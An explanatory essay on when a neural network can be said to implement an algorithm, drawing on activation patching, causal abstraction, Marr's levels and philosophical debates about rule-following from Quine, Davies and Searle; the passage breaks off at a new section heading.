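# What it means for a neural network to implement an algorithm, and when such explanations are causal

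## Functions, algorithms and the claim that a network implements one

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are right. Researchers who study the insides of these networks often explain what one does by claiming that it implements an algorithm, meaning that it carries out a particular series of steps with intermediate values. Most such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes one view in which different parts of a network learn different steps of an algorithm. There is no agreed standard for when a network implements an algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations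 Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) names the lack of a precise notion of a valid interpretation as one reason the field's methods are hard to scale.

### What a network is made of

A network consists of units arranged in layers, each unit holding a single number. The input fills the first layer. Each unit in a later layer multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight (a number attached to the connection between the two units, which stays the same for every input), adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. A common rule keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The number a unit holds is called its activation, and it changes with the input.

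*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a tiny network written by hand. In one part of it, two inputs feed two units. One unit has the weights 1 and −1, so it subtracts the second input from the first and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The other has the weights −1 and 1 and does the same with the inputs swapped. Given 5 and 3, the units hold 2 and 0. Given 4 and 4, they both hold 0. The units hold equal numbers exactly when the inputs are equal, so later layers can use them to tell "same" from "different". The weights aren't labelled with this function, so a reader has to work it out, from four weights here but billions in a large language model.

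Training sets those billions of weights automatically. It usually starts from random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error, then repeats this a very large number of times. In its ordinary form, this procedure scores outputs and doesn't require any particular steps for producing them. The result is a list of numbers without comments or variable names. A programmer who writes an adding routine knows the procedure because she chose it, whereas an engineer who trains a network to add knows only the layout, the examples and the score. Even a layout that suits some algorithm does little to guarantee that the trained network implements it, since, as *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the architecture and the learned weights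 jointly determine what the network computes. Researchers typically start from the finished network and try to recover its computation afterwards.

Anyone with a network's weights can print every multiplication in a run. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this full trace the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives a particular output on a particular input. Every network has such a trace, but it seldom helps anyone tell whether the network will work on a new kind of input. Someone who claims that a network adds 3 and 4 is picking a few quantities from the trace and asserting that they are the ones that matter.

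### One function, two algorithms

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, regardless of the steps used to compute the outputs. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, adding from left to right gives the running totals 4, 8 and 10. Adding in pairs gives 4 and 6, which sum to 10. The two procedures give the same result for every list of numbers, so they compute the same function. They are different algorithms because they produce different intermediate values, in this case 8 for the running total and 6 for the pairing. Someone who sees only the lists and their final sums cannot tell which procedure was used.

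The difference matters in practice in a layered network, because pairs can be added at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes seven successive steps from left to right but only three rounds in pairs. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this contrast in small language models, using reshufflings of three or five objects instead of numbers. The models read sequences of 100 reshufflings and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Like additions, reshufflings can be combined one at a time or in blocks that double in length from layer to layer. The researchers first worked out what traces each candidate algorithm should leave in the activations, then looked for them.

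Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step composition. Some models matched the grouping algorithm. Others matched a variant that first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then uses grouping for the rest. The order of the training examples alone could determine which of the two a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that an algorithm's traces are necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model implements it, so the experiments are better at ruling out algorithms than at confirming one.

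### Marr's three levels

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the British vision scientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) separated three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the procedure it uses, and the implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, applies these levels to a cash register. The computational level is the theory of addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure of adding the lowest digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The implementation level is the wires and transistors. A mechanical register could use gears to follow the same procedure, and an electronic register could use a different one, such as adding in binary.

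An earlier version of the scheme, in Marr's 1976 working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels. It distinguished the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed from the hardware that realises them. The extra level suits artificial networks rather well, since their weights and activations are distinct from the chip that multiplies them. Claims about what a network implements concern the weights and activations, and hardly ever the chip. The word "implementation" also has two meanings here. Marr's "implementation level" refers to the material, while in the debate about networks the word usually means the relation between a system and an algorithm it carries out.

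*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) places mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three levels to sort current research on explaining language models, and concludes that the explanations so far are partial and cover processes simpler than the models' most impressive abilities. A test score is evidence about the computational level only. The statement that a network adds 3 and 4 may also seem to be about that level only. Much of the confusion about such statements arises because writers don't say which level they mean.

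### Reading a network and intervening on it

One way to study a network at the algorithmic level is to read its activations. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some quantity from them, or use the logit lens, which converts the state in a middle layer of a language model into the words it is closest to. These methods show which information is present, but not whether later layers use it.

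To find that out, one has to intervene on the system by setting a part of it to a chosen value from outside and observing what changes. In the formal treatment that Geiger and colleagues adopt, an intervention replaces whatever normally determines that part with a constant. The part no longer depends on its usual causes, but everything downstream is computed by the same rules as before. Interventions are difficult and crude in a living brain, but in an artificial network a few lines of code can set any activation.

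The usual way to intervene on a language model is activation patching, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains with three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, the model receives the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activations at one layer and one word position with those saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts to "Paris", the copied state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new setting. In a demonstration with slightly longer prompts, the logit lens reading alone would have been a poor guide to what the state at layer 20 over the word "Tower" does. The reading ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, but copying the state changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

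The technique is also called interchange intervention. Geiger (2023), in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, defines this as setting a representation to the value it would take if the network had received a different input. The inserted value is therefore one that the network produces on some input. This is an advantage over zeroing an activation, which tends to push a network further outside its normal range, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) teaches the method as a way to "causally verify the internal algorithms" behind a model's behaviour.

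Lincroft and colleagues take an unchanged answer after a patch to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. This is a little hasty, because a component can matter even if patching it changes nothing. Suppose that a component C responds only when A and B are both in the right state. Copying A's good state into a run where B is still wrong changes nothing, but copying A's bad state into a good run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, copying A's good state into a bad run restores the behaviour, but copying its bad state into a good run changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda use these cases to distinguish tests of whether a state is sufficient to restore a behaviour from tests of whether it is necessary to maintain it. They also stress that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the parts that handle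 the landmark, but not the parts that register that the sentence is in English. The result holds only for the range of prompts tested.

### A cause or a manner of speaking

The statement "the network outputs 7 because it adds 3 and 4" could mean two things. It could be a short way of saying that the network's outputs match the sums. It could also be a causal claim that states inside the network stand for 3 and 4, that a process combines them, and that changing those states would change the answer accordingly. What evidence would show whether the algorithm causes the output or only describes it?

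The example with two numbers is too small to test much. A network that had memorised the answers to all hundred pairs of single digits would also output 7, and would output 8 if the 4 were changed to a 5. Adding three numbers involves an intermediate value, so a claim about the algorithm can be checked against it. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on causal explanation describes a hypothetical network that adds three numbers perfectly. A researcher suspects that it first adds the first two numbers, holds the third aside, and then adds it to their sum. On the input 1, 3, 5, the suspected partial sum is 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, the partial sum is 9 and the output is 15. The researcher believes that one particular hidden unit holds the partial sum, so they copy that unit's activation from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5.

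If the hypothesis is right, the network should now add 9 and 5 and output 14, which is not the correct answer to either input. An output of 9 would mean that the swap had made no difference, and an output of 15 would suggest that the unit carries the whole total. The case for the hypothesis depends on how often the network gives the predicted output over many such swaps, which researchers call interchange intervention accuracy. The Stanford AI Lab reports that trained networks can answer every test question correctly and still fall short on this measure, which means that they compute the right function without consistently taking the hypothesised steps.

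Causal abstraction, a proposed definition of implementation, builds on experiments like this one. It requires that matching interventions on the algorithm and the network have matching effects. Such experiments do not settle whether a network has the structure of a rule built into its workings or stores a statement of the rule and consults it, and "follows the rule" could describe either. Some philosophers also doubt that explaining something by a computation gives its causes. Geiger and colleagues assume that it does, and acknowledge the dissent.

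### What hangs on the answer

A summary of past behaviour is reliable for the cases it summarises, but people generally want more from an explanation. Geiger and colleagues observe that researchers see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know how it will act on untried inputs or after further training.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, show that a summary of a network's performance can mislead. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it accurately predicted the planets' paths, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. "It applies Newton's laws" would have been a fair summary of that performance. They then trained it a little further, on a small set of examples, to output the gravitational force on a planet, which anyone applying Newton's laws would be able to calculate. The network predicted the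 forces poorly. A formula fitted to its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity and changed with the portion of the data used. The test measures only outputs after the extra training, so it leaves open which computation had produced the accurate orbits. But an engineer relying on the Newtonian description would have wrongly expected the network to output the correct forces.

Knowing a model's procedure is a better guide to its behaviour. Among the models that tracked reshuffled objects, Li and colleagues found that those with the grouping algorithm generally coped with longer sequences than those that had learned the odd-or-even shortcut. As sequences grew, the shortcut models still got the odd-or-even part right at lengths where they got the full order wrong. The researchers could also push a model towards the shortcut by first training it to predict only whether the number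 of swaps was odd or even.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested on five tasks whether a model's internal causal mechanisms can be used to predict if its answers are correct. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two bounds, and the unfamiliar version replaces the dollar sign with the lira sign. Their strongest method uses the internal state that earlier work had identified as carrying the key intermediate value. It copies that state from the unfamiliar run into runs that the model is known to get right, and if the model's answer changes accordingly, it predicts that the answer to the unfamiliar input is correct. On a standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, this method beat earlier ones by 13.84% on average, including the model's own confidence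 and probes trained on activations without regard to their causal role. The advantage was clearest on unfamiliar inputs. However, the method only works once the relevant variable has been located, and for the more open-ended tasks researchers have so far identified only part of the mechanism.

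## Conforming to a rule, embodying it and representing it

When people say that a network follows a rule, they may be claiming one of three things. The weakest claim is that the network conforms to the rule, meaning that it produces the outputs the rule requires, by whatever means. A network that embodies the rule also has internal causes organised as the rule is, but it stores no statement of the rule. A network that represents the rule stores a statement of it, or has some other state with the rule as its content, and uses that statement or state.

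Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding "Rules"*, describe two drivers who stop at a red light. One stops because of the traffic regulations, while the other has never heard of them and stops because the colour is pretty. Both conform to the rule, and an observer who recorded only where the cars stopped couldn't tell the drivers apart. Planets conform to the law of gravitation too, but nobody supposes that they work out their orbits from a statement of it.

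Some writers on neural networks have denied that the distinction matters. Jeffrey Elman and his colleagues argued in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996) that networks must have rules, because networks approximate functions and functions are rules. Hahn and Chater reply that the function is only the regularity that needs explaining. If matching a regularity were enough to have a rule, planets would have the laws of gravitation, and whether a system has rules would no longer be an open question.

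The past tense in English shows how different mechanisms can use the same regularity. Most verbs add "-ed", and many irregular verbs come in families, such as "sing" and "ring". One program could store a general rule along with special rules for the families. Another could store no rules and give each new verb the same kind of past tense as the known verb that sounds most like it. Hahn and Chater note that this might work equally well for an invented verb such as "spling", since similar-sounding verbs tend to behave alike. The two programs could still differ in how quickly they learn, which verbs are difficult for them and how well they tolerate mistakes in the examples.

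### Fitting and guiding

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this problem against Noam Chomsky, the linguist who held that speakers unconsciously know the grammar of their language. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar that generate the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, and boys at another learn it by the second. The boys all end up sounding alike, so both grammars fit the behaviour of all of them, but each grammar guides only half.

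For Quine, behavior fits a rule when the rule describes it truly, and a rule guides behavior when it is among the causes of that behavior. He adds that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. The speech of native English speakers therefore fits both grammars but is guided by neither, apart from some rules remembered from school. Chomsky and his followers wanted something between fitting and guiding. They held that native speakers implicitly have one particular system of rules in mind, even though they cannot state it, and that the linguist should find that system.

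Quine accepts that speakers must have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, because they can produce far more sentences than they could have learned one by one. He questions the preference for one set of rules over another that yields the same sentences. A list of the sentences that speakers accept can't decide between the two grammars, since both predict the same list. The claim that speakers have a particular grammar in mind has content only if there are rivals of comparable simplicity. If every rival were hopelessly complicated, one could infer that speakers share the simple grammar, but, as Quine points out, linguists could then go on choosing the simplest grammar as before, and the claim about speakers would add nothing.

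Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking speakers which division is right doesn't help, because the linguist doesn't yet know what would make either one right. Quine suggests looking at speakers' other dispositions, such as which transformations or inferences they accept. Linguists do use tests of this kind. For example, English speakers readily say "Mary saw John, and Bill did too", where "did" stands in for "saw John". This is some evidence that "saw John" is a unit, and it doesn't depend on speakers having opinions about grammar.

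Thomas Nagel made a different proposal in 1969. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, he thought that speakers who recognise a rule "from the inside", as one they had been following all along, should be credited with having known it. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could recognise the more technical rules in this way. The encyclopedia adds that such recognition would not show that speakers use the rule in ordinary speech. Similarly, a cyclist can explain how her bicycle works without using that knowledge when she rides.

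Philosophers still disagree about whether Chomsky met the challenge. King's *Quine and Chomsky* reports a general consensus that he did, but argues against it. King prefers Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the rules by which speakers process them. On that view, a grammar can be true of English without determining what happens inside an English speaker. Hahn and Chater also think that going from a grammar to a mechanism is a substantial step. They would credit someone with a rule if the best available theory of the person's behaviour includes a mental representation of it, and they allow any kind of evidence to count in deciding which theory is best. They criticise Chomsky for showing little interest in the extra data that could decide between mechanisms.

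Quine's problem also applies outside language. We can't tell from a list of sums whether a network adds from left to right or in pairs, just as we can't tell from a list of acceptable sentences which grammar a speaker has.

### A single cause for many cases

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an answer in 1981, using a toy language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. The name "a" refers to John and the predicate "F" means "is bald", so "Fa" means that John is bald. One theory of this language has a hundred axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them. The two theories assign the same meanings to the same sentences. What could make the 21-axiom theory true of a speaker and the 100-axiom theory false?

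Evans distinguishes the two theories by the causes of the speaker's understanding. If the shorter theory is right, a single state connected with the name "a" contributes to the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain it. If the longer theory is right, that understanding depends on ten unrelated states. Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, explains that on this view the axioms describe dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, not the contents of the speaker's beliefs. The theory's form must then reflect the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the nervous system, that make up those dispositions.

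This gives Quine the kind of observable difference he asked for. If a speaker has a state for each word and forgets what "a" refers to, they should stop understanding all ten sentences with "a" together. If they learn a new name from one sentence, they should immediately understand it in nine others. A speaker who had learned a hundred sentences separately could lose or gain them one at a time.

Martin Davies developed the proposal in papers of 1987 and 1989, requiring the structure of derivations in the theory to mirror the causal structure in the speaker. He showed that this requirement can distinguish very similar theories. His third theory of the toy language has only twenty axioms, because it drops the general axiom for combining names with predicates and builds the same information into each predicate axiom. Forgetting a word would affect the same ten sentences under this theory as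 under the one with 21 axioms, but revision could distinguish the two. Changing a single shared state for combining names and predicates would affect all ten predicates, whereas a speaker with the information spread over ten states could change one predicate without affecting the others.

### Reading 125 strings

Davies's example of reading aloud makes the criterion easier to apply to machines. It uses three-letter strings that start with one of five consonants, have one of five vowels in the middle and end with one of five other consonants, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. If the first letters are B, F, H, M and S and the last letters are D, G, N, P and T, the strings include BAT, HEN and MUD. Each letter always has the same sound, so fifteen letter-sound rules cover all 125 strings.

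One machine has fifteen internal states, each responsible for the sound of one letter. Another has 125 entries, each with the complete pronunciation of one string. Both read every string correctly, so their outputs are identical, but damage affects them differently. If the first machine loses its state for B, it can no longer read the 5 × 5 = 25 strings that begin with B, such as BAT and BED. If the second loses its entry for BAT, it fails only on BAT and still reads the other 124 strings.

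The two machines also differ in how revisions affect them. Changing the first machine's state for B so that it produces a "p" sound alters 25 pronunciations, while editing one entry in the second machine alters only one. Adding a sixth opening letter would require one new state in the first machine and 25 new entries in the second.

On Davies's criterion, the first machine has tacit knowledge of the rule for B, meaning that it embodies the rule, because one state is the common causal factor in all 25 cases the rule covers. The second machine conforms to the rule in the same 25 cases, but they have no common causal factor. The criterion also distinguishes between machines that both have general rules. A third machine could have a state for each combination of opening letter and vowel, such as BA, and a state for each ending. It would have 25 + 5 = 30 states, and losing the one for BA would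 disturb five strings. This machine would compute the same function as the other two but embody different rules from either.

"Common causal factor" has to be understood rather narrowly. The first machine's power supply also contributes to its reading of every B string, but nobody would call it a rule for B. It contributes equally to the other hundred strings, and it doesn't explain why the 25 pronunciations begin with the same sound, whereas the state for B does.

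The pattern of breakdown is also only evidence for the causal structure, and it can mislead. Suppose the machine with 125 entries keeps all its B entries on one memory chip. If the chip burns out, the machine loses 25 strings at once and looks as if it had lost a rule. Editing the entry for BAT before the accident would have shown that the entries were separate, since the other 24 would not have changed. Researchers mostly depend on damage and learning to reveal such structure in people, but they can make the edit directly in an artificial network.

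Even a perfect result would not show whether the fifteen states work one after another from left to right, in the reverse order or all at once, because each arrangement would satisfy the criterion. To show that a machine carries out a particular algorithm, one must find a common factor for each rule and also show how the factors combine.

### Stored rules and hard-wired rules

A fourth reading machine could keep the fifteen rules in a text file, with lines such as "B at the start: make a b sound", and use a general-purpose reader to find and apply the right line. Deleting the line for B would disturb the same 25 strings as before, so the common-factor test cannot distinguish this machine from one with fifteen hard-wired states. But only the machine with the file represents its rules. An engineer can change a pronunciation by rewriting a line without touching the reader, and another program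 could use the same file to spell words from dictation. A file could also contain 125 lines, one for each whole string, so whether a machine's rules are written down is independent of whether they are general.

According to the philosopher Robert Matthews, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the received view of language is that speakers are like the machine with the file. They have an explicit internal representation of the grammar and use it whenever they speak or understand. One argument for this view, discussed in the encyclopedia, is that children learn a language by forming and testing hypotheses about it, which they could hardly do without representing the hypotheses. But a learner might use represented rules only at first, as a child uses training wheels. Evidence that a system represented a rule while learning is therefore not by itself evidence that it uses the representation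 now.

Hahn and Chater give practical reasons for caring about the difference. A single piece of knowledge added to a system with stored rules will interact with the rules already there. Such a system can learn by being told, and can easily generalise across very dissimilar items. The standard networks of the 1990s instead learned gradually from examples, generalised best between similar items, and coped well with patterns that had many exceptions. Saying that both kinds of system "follow rules" would wrongly suggest that they had the same abilities. Language models blur this contrast because a user can state a rule in a prompt, although this doesn't establish that the model then uses that rule to produce its output.

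A system can work on stored symbols without storing the rules for working on them. Jerry Fodor, who defended the view that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like mental symbols, made this point in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that a mind must explicitly represent the contents of its thoughts, but need not explicitly represent the rules that transform one thought into another. A pocket calculator, for example, stores the numbers a user types in, while its procedure for adding them may be built into the circuits.

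Daniel Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978) discusses a rule that people ascribed to a chess program although the program did not explicitly represent it. A programmer complained that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". Dennett thought the tendency emerged from the program's other processes. Whether the program embodied the rule would depend on whether those processes had a common factor. For example, one number in its scoring of positions, such as a large reward for mobile pieces, might account for the early queen moves in every opening. If unrelated calculations led to the same move in different openings, the program would only conform to the rule.

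### Why some rules must stay unwritten

Even a thorough designer cannot write down every rule that a machine uses. "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll (1895), shows why. The Tortoise accepts two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He doesn't yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles writes down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this premise too, but still doesn't draw the conclusion. He says he would need a fourth, that if all three are true, the conclusion must be true. Adding the fourth would then create the need for a fifth, and so on.

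The Tortoise has plenty of statements but lacks a disposition to move from premises to conclusions, and no extra premise can supply it. The file of letter-sound rules has the same problem. The line for B does nothing until some mechanism matches it to a letter and produces the sound. An engineer could add another line that explains how to match lines to letters, but something would then have to apply that line. At some point the machine must have parts that carry out a step without looking up how. In an ordinary computer, one stored program can interpret another, but the regress ends with the processor's circuits, which execute the most basic instructions directly.

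A system can therefore embody rules without representing any, but a system that represents and uses rules must also embody some that it doesn't represent. Hahn and Chater reserve the term "rule-following" for cases in which a representation of the rule helps to produce the behaviour. This usage is reasonable, but every system that follows rules in their sense also relies on some that it doesn't follow in that sense. A network with no stored rules would therefore not lack anything that every rule-using system needs.

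### Representing a value and representing a rule

Part of a system can vary with a feature of the input without representing it. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three conditions for part of a network to represent a feature. The part must carry information about the feature, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the feature.

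If a unit in a reading machine takes a different value for each opening letter, it satisfies the first condition. If changing the unit's value changes the sound the machine makes, the machine also uses the information, which satisfies the second. Now suppose a smudge on the page makes the unit take its value for H when the letter is B, so the machine reads BAT as "hat". The unit then misrepresents the letter, and this error explains the machine's mistake. Probes give evidence about the first condition, and interventions give evidence about the second. Researchers can also use an interchange intervention to create an error deliberately. In the example of adding three numbers, the copied value makes a unit represent a partial sum of 9 when the true one is 4.

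If that experiment succeeds, it shows that the unit represents a number, but not that anything in the network represents the rule of adding. Hahn and Chater made this point about hidden units, the ones between a network's input and output. Hidden units seem to encode the results of intermediate calculations, whereas a question about rules concerns the steps between those results. They add that a network with a single layer of weights has no hidden units. If hidden units were the rules, such a network could have no rules, yet a chain of such networks would somehow follow rules.

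The weights are the more natural place to look for a represented rule, since they determine how each layer turns one set of values into the next. Hahn and Chater doubt that weights represent anything. The weights direct the flow of activation so that the network produces the right output, and this causal account seems complete. They knew of no further generalisations about a network's behaviour that one could make by also taking the weights to represent a rule. In an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from written rules, the rules do provide a level of explanation separate from the workings of the machine.

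Harding's conditions were designed for features of the input and are harder to apply to rules. Suppose someone trains a network on recordings in which every B sounds like a D. Its weights will produce the wrong sound, and one could call this an error about English. But a hard-wired machine with two crossed wires would make the same mistake, even though the wires contain no false statement. The possibility of error therefore does little to distinguish a system that misstates a rule from one built to do something else.

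It is probably more useful to ask whether the system can use the same state for other purposes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies held that tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge partly because it is isolated from a person's other beliefs. The hard-wired state for B is isolated in this way, since it contributes only to reading B aloud. The line in the file could also help the system answer which letter makes a "b" sound. If a state in a network contributed to several such tasks, and changing it changed all of them in a consistent way, the case for saying that the network represents the rule would be much stronger.

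### Distributed networks and look-up tables

The common-factor criterion works well for a machine with one state per letter, but few trained networks have such a simple structure. In a distributed network, each input produces a pattern of activity over many units, and each weight helps process many different inputs. Such a network, having learned the 125 strings, may have no part that serves only the 25 B strings. Davies himself concluded that descriptions of networks as embodying rules are only approximately true.

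Schröder's *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) objects that the criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. Applied strictly to the reading example, the criterion requires a single state behind each of the fifteen rules. The table with 125 entries fails because its B strings have no internal cause in common. The distributed network fails for almost the opposite reason, as the same weights are involved in reading all the strings. Yet the two behave very differently. A network trained without BAG may well read it correctly, while a table without an entry for BAG cannot. Slight damage to many of the network's weights is likely to affect many strings a little, whereas damage to the table removes particular strings and leaves the rest intact. Because the criterion ignores these differences, it seems to classify the two systems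 wrongly.

Schröder proposes a modified version of the criterion and sketches how it connects with the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base, meaning the underlying physical state that accounts for them. For example, a metal conducts both electricity and heat, largely because of its freely moving electrons, and the two dispositions need not be located in separate parts of the metal. Similarly, a single set of weights could account for fifteen dispositions, one for each letter, without having fifteen separable components. The network could then embody the rule for B, but the table still could not, because its 25 B strings depend on 25 separate entries.

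This seems the right direction, but a shared base cannot be enough. A network that memorises 125 unrelated pairs of inputs and outputs also stores them in one overlapping set of weights, so if sharing weights were enough, it would embody any rule one could find in its list. The outputs for the 25 B strings must also depend on something in common that the outputs for other strings don't depend on in the same way. This could be a pattern of activity across many units rather than a separate part. One could test for it by finding the pattern that goes with an opening B and replacing it with the pattern for an opening H, while leaving the rest of the network's activity alone. If the network embodies the rules, BAT should come out as "hat", BUG as "hug", and the other 23 strings should change in the same way, including any that the experimenter did not use to find the pattern.

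Schröder also questions a larger conclusion that Davies drew from the criterion. If one mechanism responds in the same way to all the B strings, the states that encode those strings must share some property that it responds to. Davies treated this as a syntactic property, comparable to the shape of a written word, and argued from there to a language of thought, in which mental states are built from parts as sentences are. Schröder replies that this notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support that conclusion, and that Davies's argument that human thought is causally systematic begs the question. By the same reasoning, a successful test with B and H would show that the network's states for BAT and BUG share a causally important property, but not that they are built up like sentences.

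## Can a rule or an algorithm be a cause?

The reading machine's state for B is a physical part that can cause a sound, but the rule for B isn't a part of anything. Rules and algorithms are abstract, like numbers. The procedure of adding from left to right has no location, and it would still exist if every adding machine were destroyed. So it seems odd to say that an algorithm makes a network output 7. A further difficulty is that the weights and the input together determine every activation, including the output, so someone who has listed all the multiplications seems to have listed all the causes.

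Someone who blames a bridge's collapse on its shape means that the bridge had that shape, not that an abstract geometrical figure pulled it down. Similarly, "because it implements A" refers to a fact about a network, namely that its states depend on one another as A's steps do. A network can acquire this organisation in training and lose it through damage. The abstractness of algorithms is therefore less of a problem than the question of whether this organisation helps to cause the output or the multiplications alone cause it.

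### Searle on programs and hardware

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argues that a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware. He rejects the idea that the brain runs programs and that these programs cause thought. A symbol such as 0 or 1 can be a voltage, the position of a cog or the presence of water in a pipe, so it has no essential physical properties. Searle concludes that it has no causal properties as a symbol. In his view, a physical state counts as a 0 only because someone treats it as one.

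One could describe a nail as computing how far to travel into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. As Searle says, this description wouldn't help anyone understand hammering. He contrasts the nail with a person who consciously works through a calculation. In his view, the person really follows the rules, and following them helps cause the answer, whereas a calculator only behaves as if it followed them.

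Searle admits that people who use computers often cite programs as causes. They say, for example, that a key press has a certain result because the machine is running vi and not emacs (two text editors), which sounds like an ordinary causal explanation. Searle thinks that it partly relies on the programmer's intentions, much as one might explain why a novel opens with happy families by saying that it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Apart from that, the program only describes a pattern. Anyone who knows that the pattern exists knows that something causes it, and can predict its later stages from the earlier ones.

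Appealing to a programmer helps little with trained networks, because nobody chose their steps. So if Searle is right, when we say that a trained network implements A, we are saying only that something in the network produces a pattern like A's.

Searle also warns against inferring a mechanism from a good simulation. A word processor imitates a typewriter very well, but nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software. The warning is fair for explanations based on matching outputs, but it applies less when someone has tested the explanation inside the system. Such a test would rule out the word-processor explanation, because a typewriter has no internal states that correspond to the word processor's stored text.

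Searle's example from biology helps his argument less. A 1959 study explained the frog's visual system through anatomy and physiology, and Searle thinks that such an explanation makes a computational one irrelevant. But the passage he quotes describes a nerve fibre that responds to an edge in its field "no matter what the shape of the edge". That description picks out the differences that affect the fibre's response and ignores the rest, much as an algorithm does. Researchers can record every multiplication in an artificial network, and this clearly hasn't made such descriptions irrelevant there.

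Searle is right that running a program adds no new force to a machine. But a wing's shape adds no force to the metal either, and engineers still explain lift by the shape, since the same metal in a lump wouldn't fly. The organisation of a network could matter in the same way without having powers beyond those of its parts. Searle's claim that computation exists only relative to an observer is a separate matter, which depends on how freely observers may assign symbols to states. (He thought freely enough for a wall to be running a word processor.)

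### What planets don't do

According to Kepler's second law, the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, but planets don't measure areas. If networks relate to their algorithms as planets relate to Kepler's laws, the algorithms merely describe the networks.

Kepler's law would also hold for orbits that no planet has. If a rocket pushed Mars into a different orbit, the line from the sun to Mars would still sweep out equal areas in equal times, though at a new rate. A law can therefore support reliable predictions about the effects of various changes even if nothing consults it or calculates with it.

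Some philosophers think that this is enough for computation. Campbell and Yang defend this counterfactual account in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* On their account, a system computes a function if its states map onto inputs and outputs so that it would reliably turn any input into the right output. The solar system passes this test. The input is the position, velocity and mass of every body at one time, and the output is the system's state at a later time. If something moved the planets to new places, they would still end up where the laws of motion imply from there.

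Jack Copeland tried to avoid counting the solar system as a computer by requiring a computer to have an architecture and an algorithm suited to it. One algorithm for the laws of motion shifts the digits in a register one place to the right, and it would be ludicrous to suppose that the solar system contains such registers. Campbell and Yang argue that the solar system nevertheless meets Copeland's conditions. They prefer to accept that every deterministic physical system computes some function. Like David Chalmers before them, they hold that a computational description is a convenient way of describing causal organisation.

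Even so, computing a function isn't the same as implementing any particular algorithm for it, and planets differ from programs in this respect. Suppose a program predicts the position of a planet on a somewhat elongated orbit, with an eccentricity of 0.2, a quarter of the planet's year after its closest approach to the sun. The program first expresses the elapsed time as an angle M of 90 degrees. It then solves Kepler's equation, M = E − 0.2 sin E (with angles in radians), for an intermediate angle E, which is about 101 degrees. From E it calculates that the planet has moved about 112 degrees around the sun.

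If an engineer overwrites E with 120 degrees before the last step, the program answers about 130 degrees instead of 112. Nobody can do this to the planet, because E is just another way of specifying the planet's position, so changing E means moving the planet. In the program, E is a separate state that comes before the answer and helps produce it. An experimenter who swaps a network's partial sum and gets the predicted wrong total has shown that the network is like the program in this respect.

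### Real patterns

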